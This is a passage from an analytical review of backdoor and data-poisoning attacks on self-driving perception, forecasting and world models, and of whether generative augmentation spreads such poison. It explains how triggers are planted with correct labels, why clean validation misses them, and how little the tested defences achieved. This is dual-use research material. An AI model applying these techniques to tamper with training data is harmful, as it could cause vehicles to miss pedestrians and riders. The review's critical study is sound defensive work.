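They first trained a neural planner on the true object boxes and map of nuScenes, using about 1.2 million paths of annotated cars. The planner divides the area around the car into squares with sides of 0.3 metres and estimates how likely the car is to be in each square at each future moment. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, and compare the results:

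PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true boxes) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected boxes) )

Here x_{t+Δ} is the car's position after time Δ. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher values are worse.

In a simplified case with two possible outcomes, missing a single object can change the planner's output a lot or hardly at all, depending on the object. With the true boxes, the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian ahead, these become 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If it misses a parked car behind instead, the probabilities might become 0.89 and 0.11, for a divergence of about 0.0005.

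Philion and colleagues tested this on nuScenes by removing five vehicles from each scene. The choice of vehicles hardly affected NDS, but PKL became much worse when the missing vehicles were close to the car or moving fast. With random errors spread over all objects, PKL and NDS mostly agreed, although PKL penalised wrong headings more. The team also showed people scenes where PKL and the standard scores disagreed, and people agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time.

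PKL also has weaknesses. It assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the few seconds of the plan. The position its planner rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the true one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that the same detections can get different scores with another planner, so researchers should compare only scores from the same planner.

Anyone with the output boxes of Guo and colleagues' detectors could still compute PKL for the altered video and find out whether the lost accuracy concerned objects that matter to a plan, which mAP can't measure.

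### What losing one point of mAP can mean

Suppose a test set contains 20,000 annotated pedestrians and a detector makes no false alarms. After training on altered video, it misses 1,800 more pedestrians, or 9 per cent of the total. Because the nuScenes metric excludes the first 10 per cent of recall and rescales the rest, AP for pedestrians falls by ten points. If the other nine classes stay the same, mAP falls by one point, about the loss that Guo and colleagues report.

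If all 1,800 misses are on distant pavements, or each lasts only one frame, the car may follow exactly the same paths as before. If three of those misses instead occur in successive keyframes and hide the pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, the total is still 1,800 and mAP still falls by one point, but the car in the earlier braking example hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h.

This crash would barely change the open-loop scores. If the recorded driver braked at once while each of the three plans continued at the car's current speed, the three L2 errors would be about 5.8, 5.1 and 3.7 metres by ST-P3's method. Spread over 6,019 samples, they would raise the average by 2.4 millimetres, which disappears when researchers round to the nearest centimetre. The collision rate would rise by at most 0.05 percentage points, about as much as in Guo and colleagues' table.

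About 16 such situations would raise the average L2 error by 4 centimetres, but they would probably also add far more than two or three collisions. If the reported increase is real, it more likely comes from small shifts in many paths than from very large shifts in a few. Small shifts could be harmless on an open road, but the averages don't show whether any happened beside a pedestrian.

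## From 2020 to June 2026: backdoors that leave average scores intact

Altered video lowered mAP by about a point in Guo and colleagues' experiment, a drop that a developer could notice. A backdoor can do serious harm without such a drop, because the model fails only when the attacker's trigger appears. From 2020 onwards, researchers planted backdoors in driving systems by tampering with recorded data. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) later planted one in a driving world model, which predicted an empty road when a delivery rider was approaching.

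### Why clean validation misses a backdoor

The error rate on a test set is a weighted average:

error = (1 − p) · e_clean + p · e_trigger

Here p is the share of test cases that contain the trigger, e_clean is the error rate on cases without it, and e_trigger is the error rate on cases with it. If no validation scene contains the trigger, p is zero and e_trigger has no effect on the result, even if it is 100 per cent.

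A few accidental triggers in the validation data would barely change the average scores. Suppose the validation scenes contain 2,000 bicycles, five of which carry the trigger, and a detector misses those five but finds all the others without false alarms. The misses lower AP for bicycles by about 0.28 points and mAP by about 0.03, usually too little to show in a score with one decimal place. The error terms in NDS wouldn't reveal the misses either, because they cover only objects that the detector has found. On the road, however, the attacker chooses where the trigger appears.

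Researchers therefore report a clean score, measured without the trigger, and an attack success rate, measured with it. They also need to know how often an unpoisoned model fails when the same trigger is present, because a strange object on a pedestrian's back might cause errors in any detector, even one without a backdoor.

### Four attacks through recorded data

*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy et al., 2020) attacked a traffic-light classifier in the CARLA simulator. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) attacked models that forecast where other vehicles will drive. Two later papers attacked 3D detectors trained on KITTI, an older set of European road recordings. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang et al., 2024) targeted detectors that combine a camera with lidar, and *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li,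 2026) targeted detectors that use lidar alone.

| Model under attack | Poisoned share | Clean score, before → after | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light classifier | 3 of 37 lights | 98.25% → not reported | no rate; accuracy 77% |
| HiVT (forecasts) | 5% | error 0.66 → 0.75 m | 91.1% |
| MMTransformer (forecasts) | 5% | error 0.70 → 1.56 m | 77.9% |
| MVX-Net (camera and lidar) | 15% | 93.75 → 88.65 mAP | 95.3% |
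| Focals Conv-F (camera and lidar) | 15% | 94.83 → 95.13 mAP | 90.5% |
| EPNet (camera and lidar) | 15% | 94.38 → 95.65 mAP | 92.4% |
| PointPillars (lidar) | 0.5% | 63.6 → 57.5 mAP | 73% |

The success rates can't be ranked because each team defines success differently. The mAP figures aren't comparable with those from nuScenes either, because KITTI scores detections by how much the boxes overlap, and Chaturvedi and colleagues tested only cars that are easy to detect.

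### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel and colleagues trained their classifier in one simulated town. Its accuracy was only 65.5 per cent in a second town with different traffic lights. Retraining it there on clean data raised accuracy to 98.25 per cent, but the need to retrain also gave an attacker an opportunity.

The attacker rents electronic billboards beside some traffic lights. While the car collects training images, each billboard shows a different animal for red, yellow and green. People label every light correctly, and the attacker never alters the files. But the animal predicts the label as well as the light does, so the network can learn to use either. Once the trained network is driving the car, the attacker swaps the animals so that they no longer match the lights.

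Accuracy under attack was 77 per cent with billboards at 3 of the 37 lights, 62 per cent with 18 and 34 per cent with all 37. A classifier that relied only on the animals would have scored zero, because each animal now appeared with a different colour. The false association also carried over to new places. Accuracy was 85 per cent with 3 poisoned lights in training and the test billboards at other lights.

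Retraining only part of the network limited the damage. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 74 per cent when the team retrained about a fifth of the parameters and 62 per cent when they retrained all of them.

Patel and colleagues show that correct labels don't prevent poisoning, but they give no score for the poisoned classifier at traffic lights without swapped billboards, so the attack may also have lowered its ordinary accuracy.

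### False forecasts of other vehicles

The trigger in the 2023 attack is a rare but physically possible movement by a vehicle near the car. This movement causes the poisoned model to forecast a false path, such as a turn towards the car. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues disguised the false paths in the training data by reshaping the lanes to fit them.

They count an attack as successful if the forecast error is more than 1 metre larger than the unpoisoned model's. They count a forecast on an ordinary sample as unaffected if its error is less than half a metre larger. By this measure, 95 per cent of HiVT's ordinary forecasts were unaffected, although its average error rose by 14 per cent.

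MMTransformer's average error on ordinary samples more than doubled. A developer who knew the model's earlier score would notice this immediately, so a successful backdoor doesn't necessarily stay hidden.

The follow-up tests are less reliable than the main results. One varied the number of attacking vehicles from one to four, and another raised the poisoned share from 5 to 50 per cent. The 16 success rates reported for the four models are the same in both tests, to two decimal places. At least one set was probably copied by mistake, so the effect of a larger poisoned share is uncertain.

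### Backdoors in 3D detectors

Detectors that combine a camera with lidar often use image features only where lidar points fall. This removes most of a small visual trigger. On Focals Conv-F, three earlier camera attacks succeeded in less than 8 per cent of cases. Chaturvedi and colleagues designed a trigger that survives this step. In the poisoned data, they shrank the bounding boxes of cars with the trigger, and they counted an attack as successful if the detector then predicted a smaller box.

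Clean mAP rose slightly for two of the three detectors but fell by 5.1 points for MVX-Net. An attack variant that made cars disappear from MVX-Net's output was harder to notice because it lowered clean mAP by only 0.9 points. It succeeded in 94.7 per cent of cases.

Anyone who looked at the poisoned examples in this attack could see that the altered boxes didn't fit the cars, and 15 per cent of the training data is a large amount to tamper with. Parsons and Li avoided both problems by poisoning 16 of 3,260 training frames and changing no labels. Their trigger was a dense cluster of extra lidar points, which they placed on cars that kept the label "car", so the detector learned to associate the cluster with cars. In the test, they placed the same cluster on pedestrians and cyclists.

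PointPillars then misclassified 63 per cent of the pedestrians and 83 per cent of the cyclists as cars. It missed nearly all the others, so the trigger disrupted 99 per cent of detections in total.

It isn't clear how much of this effect comes from the poison. Parsons and Li also trained a detector with a trigger whose points were in random positions. That trigger disrupted every detection, and the detector reported a car in 42 per cent of cases. The gap between this and the optimised trigger's 73 per cent shows only the benefit of optimising the trigger. A dense cluster of points might hide a pedestrian from an unpoisoned detector too, but Parsons and Li don't report that test.

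With SECOND, another lidar detector, the random trigger did better than the optimised one, at 56.5 per cent against 47.5, even though the team poisoned 10 per cent of the data. The optimised trigger did better only when the team counted just the cars detected with high confidence.

Clean mAP was 6.1 points lower than for the published PointPillars model the team started from. Parsons and Li attribute this to the additional fine-tuning, but they didn't fine-tune a detector on clean data to check. Their wider tests support this explanation, because the loss was roughly 5 to 9 points at every poisoned share from 0.1 to 15 per cent, whereas damage from the poison should increase with the share. Even so, a developer who compared the new detector with the published one would see a far larger drop than Guo and colleagues reported.

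### Defences against these attacks

The few defences that these teams tested had little effect. Chaturvedi and colleagues tried three on MVX-Net, where the attack succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases without a defence. Adding noise to the camera images lowered this to 94.9 per cent, and compressing them lowered it to 95.0 per cent. Training with a strong penalty on large parameters, followed by normal fine-tuning, lowered it to 93.1 per cent.

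Rare poisoned samples can cause unusually large training updates, so Pourkeshavarz and colleagues limited such updates and added noise to them. The attack's success rate fell from 91.1 to 88.5 per cent for HiVT and from 78.6 to 74.0 per cent for MMTransformer. The defence also made ordinary forecasts slightly worse.

Parsons and Li explain why existing defences might fail but did not test any. Checking labels wouldn't help because the labels are correct. Many other methods look for unusual examples by comparing one set of features per input, but the many objects in a driving scene can hide a small trigger. A filter that removes suspicious lidar points could also remove some of the few points that come from a distant pedestrian.

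These arguments are plausible, but they concern general-purpose defences. A filter built to find this kind of cluster might work, and Parsons and Li don't claim that defence is impossible.

### BadDreamer: a rider missing from the forecast

Shuai and colleagues attacked two published models, VaViM and VaVAM. VaViM is a driving world model that predicts the next frames of a front-camera video. It represents each frame as a series of discrete codes, called tokens, and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts text. VaVAM, the action module, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal features and a route command.

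The team fine-tuned VaViM on nuScenes recordings, divided into 28,130 training windows and 6,019 validation windows. Each window has four past frames and four future frames. In the poisoned windows, they edited an approaching delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the past frames and left the future frames unedited, so the rider does not appear in them.

Every future frame is therefore genuine, and the past frames look plausible. Only the change from one to the other is false, because a rider who was approaching has suddenly gone. VaViM learns this change through its normal training loss:

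L = − Σ log P_θ(q_i | q_1, …, q_{i−1})

The sum runs over the tokens q_i of the future frames, and P_θ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The model lowers the loss by continuing each road user's movement in ordinary windows and by predicting an empty road in poisoned ones. It can do well on both if it learns to predict that the yellow rider will disappear.

Shuai and colleagues then kept VaViM fixed and trained VaVAM on unaltered driving paths. VaVAM learned to associate features of a clear road with driving on. When the poisoned VaViM produces those features despite an approaching rider, VaVAM plans to drive on. Checking the path labels would reveal nothing wrong, because the attacker hadn't changed them.

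Unlike in Guo and colleagues' attack, the attacker doesn't have to know the model's parameters or interfere while it generates video, but does have to get altered clips into the fine-tuning data. Later, a matching rider has to appear in front of the car.

### How often the rider disappeared

Shuai and colleagues mainly tested windows with the rider in all four past frames. They counted the rider as erased if no rider appeared in any of the four predicted frames. They classed an action as unsafe if the car should have slowed down, given way or stopped but VaVAM planned to drive on.

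| Poisoned share in VaViM's fine-tuning | Rider erased | Unsafe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

Even the clean model lost the rider in almost a fifth of the tests, so the last row doesn't show the effect of poisoning alone. Poisoning at 5 per cent raised the rate of both failures together by 73.7 percentage points over the clean model.

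In another test, which added windows with the rider in only some of the past frames, the rate of both failures was 61.2 per cent at 2.5 per cent poison and 64.8 per cent at 5 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for the clean model. The backdoor therefore worked best when the rider was visible for longer, but it didn't require an exact copy of the training pattern.

Similar objects also activated the backdoor. The model poisoned at 5 per cent erased the object and planned an unsafe action in 24.6 per cent of tests with a rider in blue and 31.4 per cent of tests with a yellow bicycle. Shuai and colleagues take these lower rates as evidence that the backdoor responds mainly to the intended rider. But the rates are about 2 and 2.5 times the clean model's rate for the yellow rider, so some ordinary cyclists might also activate it. If so, a validation set with enough cyclists could reveal the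 backdoor even if none matched the trigger exactly.

The team calls the rider a physical trigger, but it used edited images in both training and testing. VaViM might have learned to erase objects that show traces of editing, not just riders in yellow. The blue rider partly tests for this, since the team added it the same way and the model erased it less often. Filming a real rider with a yellow helmet would be a better test.

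### The number of test windows

The paper doesn't make clear how many tests these percentages are based on. Its appendix lists 28 attack validation windows for the 5 per cent setting and 14 for the 2.5 per cent setting. It lists none for the clean model, although the paper reports results for that model too.

The reported rates of 92.5 and 90.3 per cent can't come from those windows, because 26 successes in 28 tests would give 92.9 per cent and 25 would give 89.3 per cent. All the rates in the table except 90.3 would fit a test set of 80 windows, so the team may have used a separate set that it doesn't describe.

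The main result doesn't depend on the exact number of windows, because a rise from 18.8 to 92.5 per cent would be far too large to attribute to chance even with 28 independent ones. The difference between the two poisoned models is less certain. With 80 windows, 86.2 and 92.5 per cent would be 69 and 74 erased riders, a difference of only five. Windows from the same scene also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate scenes.

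The poisoned share is also uncertain. In the 5 per cent setting, each pass through the data included 1,707 poisoned windows. That is 6.1 per cent of the 28,130 training windows, but 5 per cent of the training and validation windows combined. Either the team calculated the share from the wrong total, or it also fine-tuned the model on validation windows. In the second case, the clean scores would partly come from data the model had already seen.

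Many of the poisoned windows probably showed the rider in only some of the past frames. The 5 per cent setting used 1,500 edited frames but 2,613 training windows. If each window starts at a different frame, at most 1,500 of them can show the rider in all four past frames.

### Does the missing rider cause the unsafe plan?

Shuai and colleagues argue that VaVAM keeps driving because VaViM has removed the rider from its forecast. The clean model's results fit this explanation, since about two-thirds of the plans were unsafe when the rider had disappeared, compared with 6 per cent when the rider was still visible.

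The results at 2.5 per cent poison fit the explanation less well. The rider remained visible in 13.8 per cent of tests, and VaVAM planned an unsafe action without a complete erasure in the same percentage. It must therefore have planned an unsafe action every time the rider was still visible, but only 81 per cent of the time when the rider had disappeared. At 5 per cent poison, the rates were about 55 per cent when the rider was visible and 93 per cent when the rider had disappeared, which fits the explanation better.

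The strict definition of erasure could explain this. If the rider appears in the first predicted frame and then vanishes, the test doesn't count as an erasure, but VaVAM may still plan as if the road were clear. VaVAM also uses internal features, which may have lost information about the rider even when the predicted picture still shows the rider. Researchers could separate these possibilities by counting how many predicted frames show the rider in each test and comparing the plans across those counts.

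Another difficulty is that the team counts a plan as unsafe if it ends at least 1.0 units ahead of the car, but does not give the unit. If it is metres, even an emergency stop would count as unsafe, because the car in the earlier braking example needs 8.3 metres to stop. Most swerves would also count as unsafe, although the paper gives a swerve to the left as an example of a safe response. In that case, either the team applied further conditions or the car was almost stationary in many of the tests.

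### Better clean scores after poisoning

A developer who compared the models on ordinary data would have preferred the poisoned ones:

| Poisoned share | FID of predicted frames | Error of the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| 2.5% | 23.1 | 33.7 |
| 5% | 22.8 | 33.8 |

Lower is better in both columns. The path error is the average distance between the recorded path and the best of ten plans. Shuai and colleagues give no unit, but the figures may be in centimetres, since an average error of 37 metres would make the planner useless.

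The paper describes the clean and poisoned scores as comparable, but FID is 23 per cent lower at a 5 per cent poisoning rate and the path error is 9 per cent lower. There is no obvious reason false clips should improve ordinary predictions. Chance or unequal training could explain the difference. The team saved each model after 2 and 20 passes through the data but doesn't say which version it tested.

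This makes the clean model a questionable baseline. If it was trained less effectively, it may have lost the rider more often than a well-trained clean model would, and the table would then understate the effect of the poison. Several clean and poisoned runs of equal length would show how much the scores vary.

The driving test is also open-loop, so its results can't show what would happen as the car approached the rider. In a closed-loop test, VaViM might repeat its mistake because each new frame would still show the rider. The backdoor might also stop working as the rider looked larger, or a separate emergency-braking system could stop the car.

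### From a false forecast to a detector's training data

The poisoned world model in this experiment feeds the planner directly and doesn't produce training data for a detector. The four earlier attacks don't involve that route either, because they all poison the final model's own training data. Shuai and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study of training-time backdoors in driving video world models.

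The planted fault might not carry over to a detector in the same form. If a developer generates training video with the poisoned model and keeps the rider's original box in the labels, the detector trains on an empty road with a box marking a rider. As with the missing van earlier, this would encourage false alarms rather than teach the detector to overlook riders. If the developer instead labels the generated frames by what they show, the empty road has no box and the label is correct.

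A detector that works from single images would need examples of visible riders without boxes to learn to miss riders. A generator that only removes riders doesn't produce such examples. A detector that combines several frames, such as StreamPETR, might be more vulnerable, because its input would show the rider in earlier frames and an empty road in later ones, and it could learn that this kind of rider disappears. These are inferences from how the models train, and the five studies don't test them.

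The number of faulty frames could also be small, because the generator makes the mistake mainly when its input contains the trigger, and a developer's recordings may include few riders with yellow helmets. The lidar attack needed only 16 poisoned frames, but Parsons and Li optimised its trigger for that purpose.

Researchers could test this route by generating equal amounts of labelled video with a clean and a poisoned generator, using the same inputs, some of which contain the trigger. They could then train one copy of a detector on each set and test both copies with and without the trigger. If the backdoor had carried over, the copy trained on the poisoned generator's video would do much worse than the other when the trigger was present, but about as well when it was absent.

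## July 2026: whether generative augmentation dilutes or amplifies poison

A generator trained on partly poisoned data may produce output that contains less poison than the original data, or more. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues), presented at a security conference in July 2026, used simple 3D shapes and reported that poison did more harm after passing through a generator. Earlier studies with image generators had found effects in both directions.

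### The case for each outcome

The argument for dilution is that a generator mostly learns what its examples have in common. If 2% of lorry pictures carry a small mark, the generator can fit its data well without ever drawing it. Diffusion models also tend to lose fine detail when they compress images and remove noise.

Generative augmentation may amplify poison because poison is often very regular. A mark that looks the same in every picture is easier for the generator to learn than the varied lorries behind it. Once the generator has learned the mark, the developer can unknowingly produce any number of new copies.

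Suppose the developer keeps n originals, of which a share p is poisoned, and adds m generated examples, of which a share q carries the poison. The poisoned share of the combined set is

(n · p + m · q) / (n + m)

If p is 2 per cent, 1,000 originals include 20 poisoned examples. Adding 1,000 generated examples lowers the poisoned share to 1 per cent if the generator never reproduces the poison, but raises it to 6 per cent if a tenth of the output carries the poison. The lower share doesn't guarantee less harm, because all 20 poisoned originals remain and Parsons and Li's lidar backdoor needed only 16 poisoned frames.

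### Shapes with half their points missing

Lazrag and colleagues trained a classifier on two classes of object from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D shapes. They used 1,500 shapes from each class for training and 300 others from each for testing. To poison the data, they removed half the points at random from up to 40 per cent of one class's training shapes and left the labels unchanged. This poison contains no trigger and is meant to make the classifier miss objects of that class.

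In the baseline runs, the classifier trained on the poisoned shapes directly. In the other runs, the team first trained 3D-GAN, a generator from 2016, on the poisoned class. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated examples from real ones. The classifier then learned the poisoned class from the GAN's output. The training sets were the same size, the test shapes were unaltered, and the results are averages of five runs:

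| Poisoned share of the class | Added misses without the GAN | Added misses with the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Poisoning 10 per cent of the shapes did slightly more harm with the GAN than poisoning 40 per cent did without it. At 40 per cent, adding the GAN lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.93 to 0.79. It also lowered the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for random guessing, from 0.88 to 0.70.

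The percentages of added misses understate the damage to the poisoned class. Lazrag and colleagues divide the added misses by all 600 test shapes, although only the 300 shapes of the poisoned class can be missed. At 40 per cent poison, the classifier therefore missed about 12 per cent more of that class without the GAN and 35 per cent more with it. The F1 scores and Matthews correlations are closely consistent with this reading.

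### What the comparison leaves open

Lazrag and colleagues conclude that augmentation amplifies the poison, but their generated shapes replaced the originals instead of adding to them. At 40 per cent poison, the baseline classifier still had 900 intact shapes of the class. The augmented classifier had none, because all its examples came from a GAN trained on intact and damaged shapes together. Some of the difference between the two classifiers may come from losing the intact originals.

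The team also says augmentation can increase the number of poisoned samples. It shows a shape generated by a GAN trained on poisoned data, but doesn't count how many of the GAN's shapes were damaged.

Another problem is that one class consisted entirely of generated shapes and the other entirely of originals. The classifier could have learned to recognise traces of the GAN instead of the objects, and would then miss real objects, which lack them. This probably mattered little when the data were clean, since the added misses alone account for almost all of the low F1 score at 40 per cent. But the traces could have become stronger as poison made the GAN's output worse. Generating shapes for both classes and keeping the originals would remove both problems.

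The task is also much simpler than 3D detection. The classifier only chooses between two classes for a single isolated shape, and 3D-GAN can't generate whole scenes as a driving world model does. Lazrag and colleagues suggest that other attacks and generators may give similar results, but they tested only one of each.

### The estimated effect on driving decisions

To estimate how the missed shapes could affect a vehicle, the team built a graph of its parts and tasks. The graph has three assets (sensors, training data and a control unit), three functions such as object detection, and three processes such as decision making. Each link has a probability that a fault in one part affects the next. The team enters the rate of added misses at the training data, and the program calculates how far the fault spreads.

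The estimated impact on decision making at 40 per cent poison was 4 per cent without the GAN and 13 per cent with it. The calculation used no vehicle or planner. Lazrag and colleagues set the links between functions and processes by hand from their knowledge of vehicles, and derived the links between assets from nuScenes.

The graph adds little independent evidence. All five published impact figures for decision making are about three-quarters of the input miss rate, to the nearest whole per cent, so the threefold difference between 4 and 13 per cent comes from the shape classifier. If the team had divided the misses by the 300 shapes in the poisoned class, the same multiplier would have given about 9 and 26 per cent.

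### Augmentation without a generator

Lazrag and colleagues contrast their result with studies in which augmentation weakened poison, but two of the main ones didn't use a generative model. *SanitAIs* (Karra, Ashcraft and Costello, 2021) started with image classifiers that had been backdoored by poisoning 20 per cent of their training images with either a colour filter over the whole picture or a small mark in one corner. It then trained the classifiers further to give the same output for a picture and a randomly altered copy of it. A backdoor depends on a very specific feature, so this should make the classifier rely less on that feature. The paper reports that this removed backdoors more effectively than earlier methods.

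*Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies images that their owners had poisoned with faint changes to stop others from training on them. Its method alters the images further, favouring the changes that cause the largest classification errors. The paper reports results comparable to training on clean data for four image datasets, and says a faster version without the search for large errors was also highly effective.

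Rotating or recolouring a picture can disrupt poison in that picture, but it doesn't teach a model to draw the poison in new ones, so these results don't conflict with those from 3D-GAN. Attackers can also prepare for augmentation, and *ARMOR* (2025) describes faint changes designed to survive it. In a test that protected two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, a classifier trained with augmentation reached 28.7 per cent accuracy on those classes, compared with 50.8 per cent under an older type of protection. Researchers continue to develop defences, including the one in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

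### More triggers, but a weaker backdoor

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* that diffusion models can multiply a trigger and still weaken the backdoor. In their main tests, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette (ten classes of photographs) and Caltech15 (15 classes of 200 photographs each). They put a trigger on some pictures and relabelled them as a target class. In ImageNette, for example, a photograph of a church might be given a small black-and-white square and the target label "garbage truck".

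At 10 per cent poison, 73.4 per cent of the pictures the model generated for "garbage truck" contained the square. If the ten classes were equally large, about 47 per cent of the training pictures with that label contained it. The square appeared with something other than a garbage truck in 54 per cent of the generated pictures and on a realistic garbage truck in another 19.4 per cent, although no original truck picture had the square.

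At 1 per cent poison, most of the generated squares appeared on garbage trucks. Those pictures are correctly labelled, so a classifier can learn from the truck and is less likely to rely on the square. The balance shifted towards wrongly labelled pictures at about 5 per cent poison.

Pan and colleagues then trained one ResNet-50 classifier on the poisoned originals and another on an equal number of generated pictures. The table gives the share of test pictures with the trigger that each put in the target class:

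| Pictures and trigger | 1% poison: originals → generated | 5% poison: originals → generated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.1% → 0.7% | 99.4% → 55.6% |
| ImageNette, faint overlay | 64.6% → 1.4% | 96.3% → 10.4% |
| ImageNette, slight warping | 95.7% → 1.7% | 99.8% → 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 95.5% → 1.3% | 99.8% → 9.6% |
| Caltech15, faint overlay | 83.0% → 47.7% | 95.9% → 64.8% |
| Caltech15, slight warping | 90.0% → 29.6% | 99.8% → 52.4% |

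The backdoor became weaker in every row but often remained dangerous. Pan and colleagues write that its success rate falls below 2 per cent at a 1 per cent poison rate, which is true for ImageNette but for only one of the three triggers on Caltech15. Training on generated pictures also made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary ones. With the square trigger at a 1 per cent poison rate, accuracy fell from 99.4 to 96.9 per cent on ImageNette and from 99.8 to 90.7 per cent on Caltech15.

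The attack's success rate varied just as much between classifiers. With the faint overlay on 5 per cent of ImageNette, it was 10.4 per cent for ResNet-50, 50.6 per cent for VGG-16 and 68.0 per cent for DenseNet-121, all trained on generated pictures.

### Triggers on correctly labelled pictures

Generated triggers can be harmful even when the labels are correct. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used triggers that can create a backdoor without false labels, and put them only on images that already belonged to the target class. They trained diffusion models from scratch on these images, then trained classifiers on equal amounts of clean real images and generated ones.

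On CIFAR-10, the generator strengthened some backdoors and weakened others. The comparison is with a classifier trained directly on real data with the same poisoned share:

| Trigger | All target-class pictures poisoned: direct → through generator | Half poisoned: direct → through generator |
|---|---|---|
| SIG (regular waves) | 96.8% → 99.6% | 91.4% → 76.3% |
| LC (simple, faint mark) | 67.3% → 72.2% | 36.2% → 14.1% |
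| Narcissus (fine detail) | 98.8% → 63.3% | 97.9% → 58.6% |
| COMBAT (fine detail) | 97.7% → 75.0% | 93.3% → 63.5% |

Only simple triggers became more effective, and only when every target-class picture carried them. When only half the pictures were poisoned, the generator reproduced the trigger less consistently. At a higher resolution, even the wave pattern's effectiveness fell from 75.6 to 66.8 per cent.

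Accuracy on ordinary images would have given a developer little reason to suspect poisoning. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with the poisoned generators' output were 94.2 to 94.6 per cent accurate, compared with 94.5 per cent using a clean generator's output and 93.8 per cent using only clean real images.

### Which conditions favour each outcome

The poisoned share matters, but studies measure it differently. Pan and colleagues count it over the whole data set, so their 1 per cent on ImageNette amounts to about 8 per cent of the pictures labelled "garbage truck". That is close to the lowest share in the 3D-GAN experiment, where poison affected 10 per cent of one class. Yet the ImageNette backdoors almost disappeared, while the damage from missing points increased fivefold. (The 2.5 and 5 per cent in BadDreamer are shares of video windows, which have no classes, so they don't fit either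 scale.)

The type of poison probably explains much of this contrast. A backdoor depends on the link between a trigger and a wrong label, and a generator can break that link by drawing the trigger on an object that matches its label. Missing points make a class's training examples look different from real objects, and a generator can add the same fault to otherwise intact examples. This is an inference, since nobody has tested both kinds of poison with the same generator.

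The poison's effect also depends on how the generator is trained and how it samples images. When Lu and colleagues used standard fine-tuning to train Stable Diffusion on images with the COMBAT trigger, the resulting backdoor worked in only 2.5 per cent of cases. A training method adapted to the attack raised this to 46.5 per cent. The low figure may not apply to simpler triggers, because Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned models readily reproduced the square. They also found that triggers appeared more often when the generator followed its text prompt more strictly, and less often when sampling was more random.

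These findings could apply to driving world models fine-tuned on partly poisoned recordings. They don't explain the losses in the 800-frame experiment, because Guo and colleagues didn't poison the generator's training data.

None of the three studies with generators tested the most ordinary form of augmentation, which adds the generator's output to the poisoned originals. Lazrag and colleagues and Pan and colleagues replaced the originals, and Lu and colleagues mixed the output with clean pictures. On ImageNette at 1 per cent poison, training on the originals alone gave the square an 87 per cent success rate. A model trained on both the originals and the generated pictures would probably still learn the backdoor, even if every generated picture were harmless.

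## Late 2026: larger shares of generated data and ways to check them

The 800 altered frames that Guo and colleagues tested probably equalled about 3 per cent of the recorded keyframes in the training set. Other groups have trained detectors on much larger shares of generated data, in some cases using as many generated clips as recorded ones. A tampered generator could affect far more of such a training set, and few developers would have the resources to inspect all the generated data by eye.

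### Night and rain from ordinary scenes

In *FrozenDrive*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) turn ordinary scenes into night or rain scenes and train a planner on them. In their generator, they keep every parameter of Stable Diffusion fixed because they found that training even a few extra layers made it worse at following requests such as "heavy snow". They use driving data to train only the parts that feed in the map, boxes, depth and camera positions.

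The team divided the nuScenes training samples into 19,685 normal ones, 2,863 at night and 5,060 in rain. They trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner with a built-in detector, on the normal samples. In the augmented runs, the program replaced a normal sample with a generated night version 15 per cent of the time, or with a rain version 26 per cent of the time, and kept the original labels. These rates match the ratios of recorded night and rain samples to normal ones. The tests used 12 recorded night scenes and 12 recorded rain scenes:

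| Training data | Night: mAP / NDS / L2 error | Rain: mAP / NDS / L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal recordings only | 6.6 / 15.2 / 1.40 m | 31.6 / 41.2 / 0.75 m |
| With image filters | 7.4 / 13.1 / 1.24 m | 30.8 / 39.9 / 0.76 m |
| With DriveArena | 8.9 / 17.5 / 1.09 m | 33.5 / 45.3 / 0.71 m |
| With MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 / 17.3 / 1.11 m | 33.9 / 42.2 / 0.73 m |
| With FrozenDrive | 18.2 / 25.0 / 0.93 m | 35.2 / 44.3 / 0.58 m |

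The image filters darken pictures or add rain by fixed rules, and DriveArena and MagicDrive-V2 are other generators. Some of the gain over the first row may come from longer training, because the baseline detector seems to have trained for 100 epochs and the others for 20 more. The comparison with the filters is fairer, and there FrozenDrive's mAP was still 10.7 points higher at night and 4.4 points higher in rain. DriveArena had the best NDS in rain, although Jeong and colleagues write that their method improved detection over all the alternatives. They also claim lower collision rates but give no figures.

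FrozenDrive's scenes lowered the L2 error at night by 47 centimetres, about twelve times the 4 centimetres that Guo and colleagues' attack reportedly added. The planner in the FrozenDrive experiment learned what night looks like almost entirely from generated pictures, so tampering with them could do much more harm at night than an average over all scenes would suggest.

### Car views from roadside sensors

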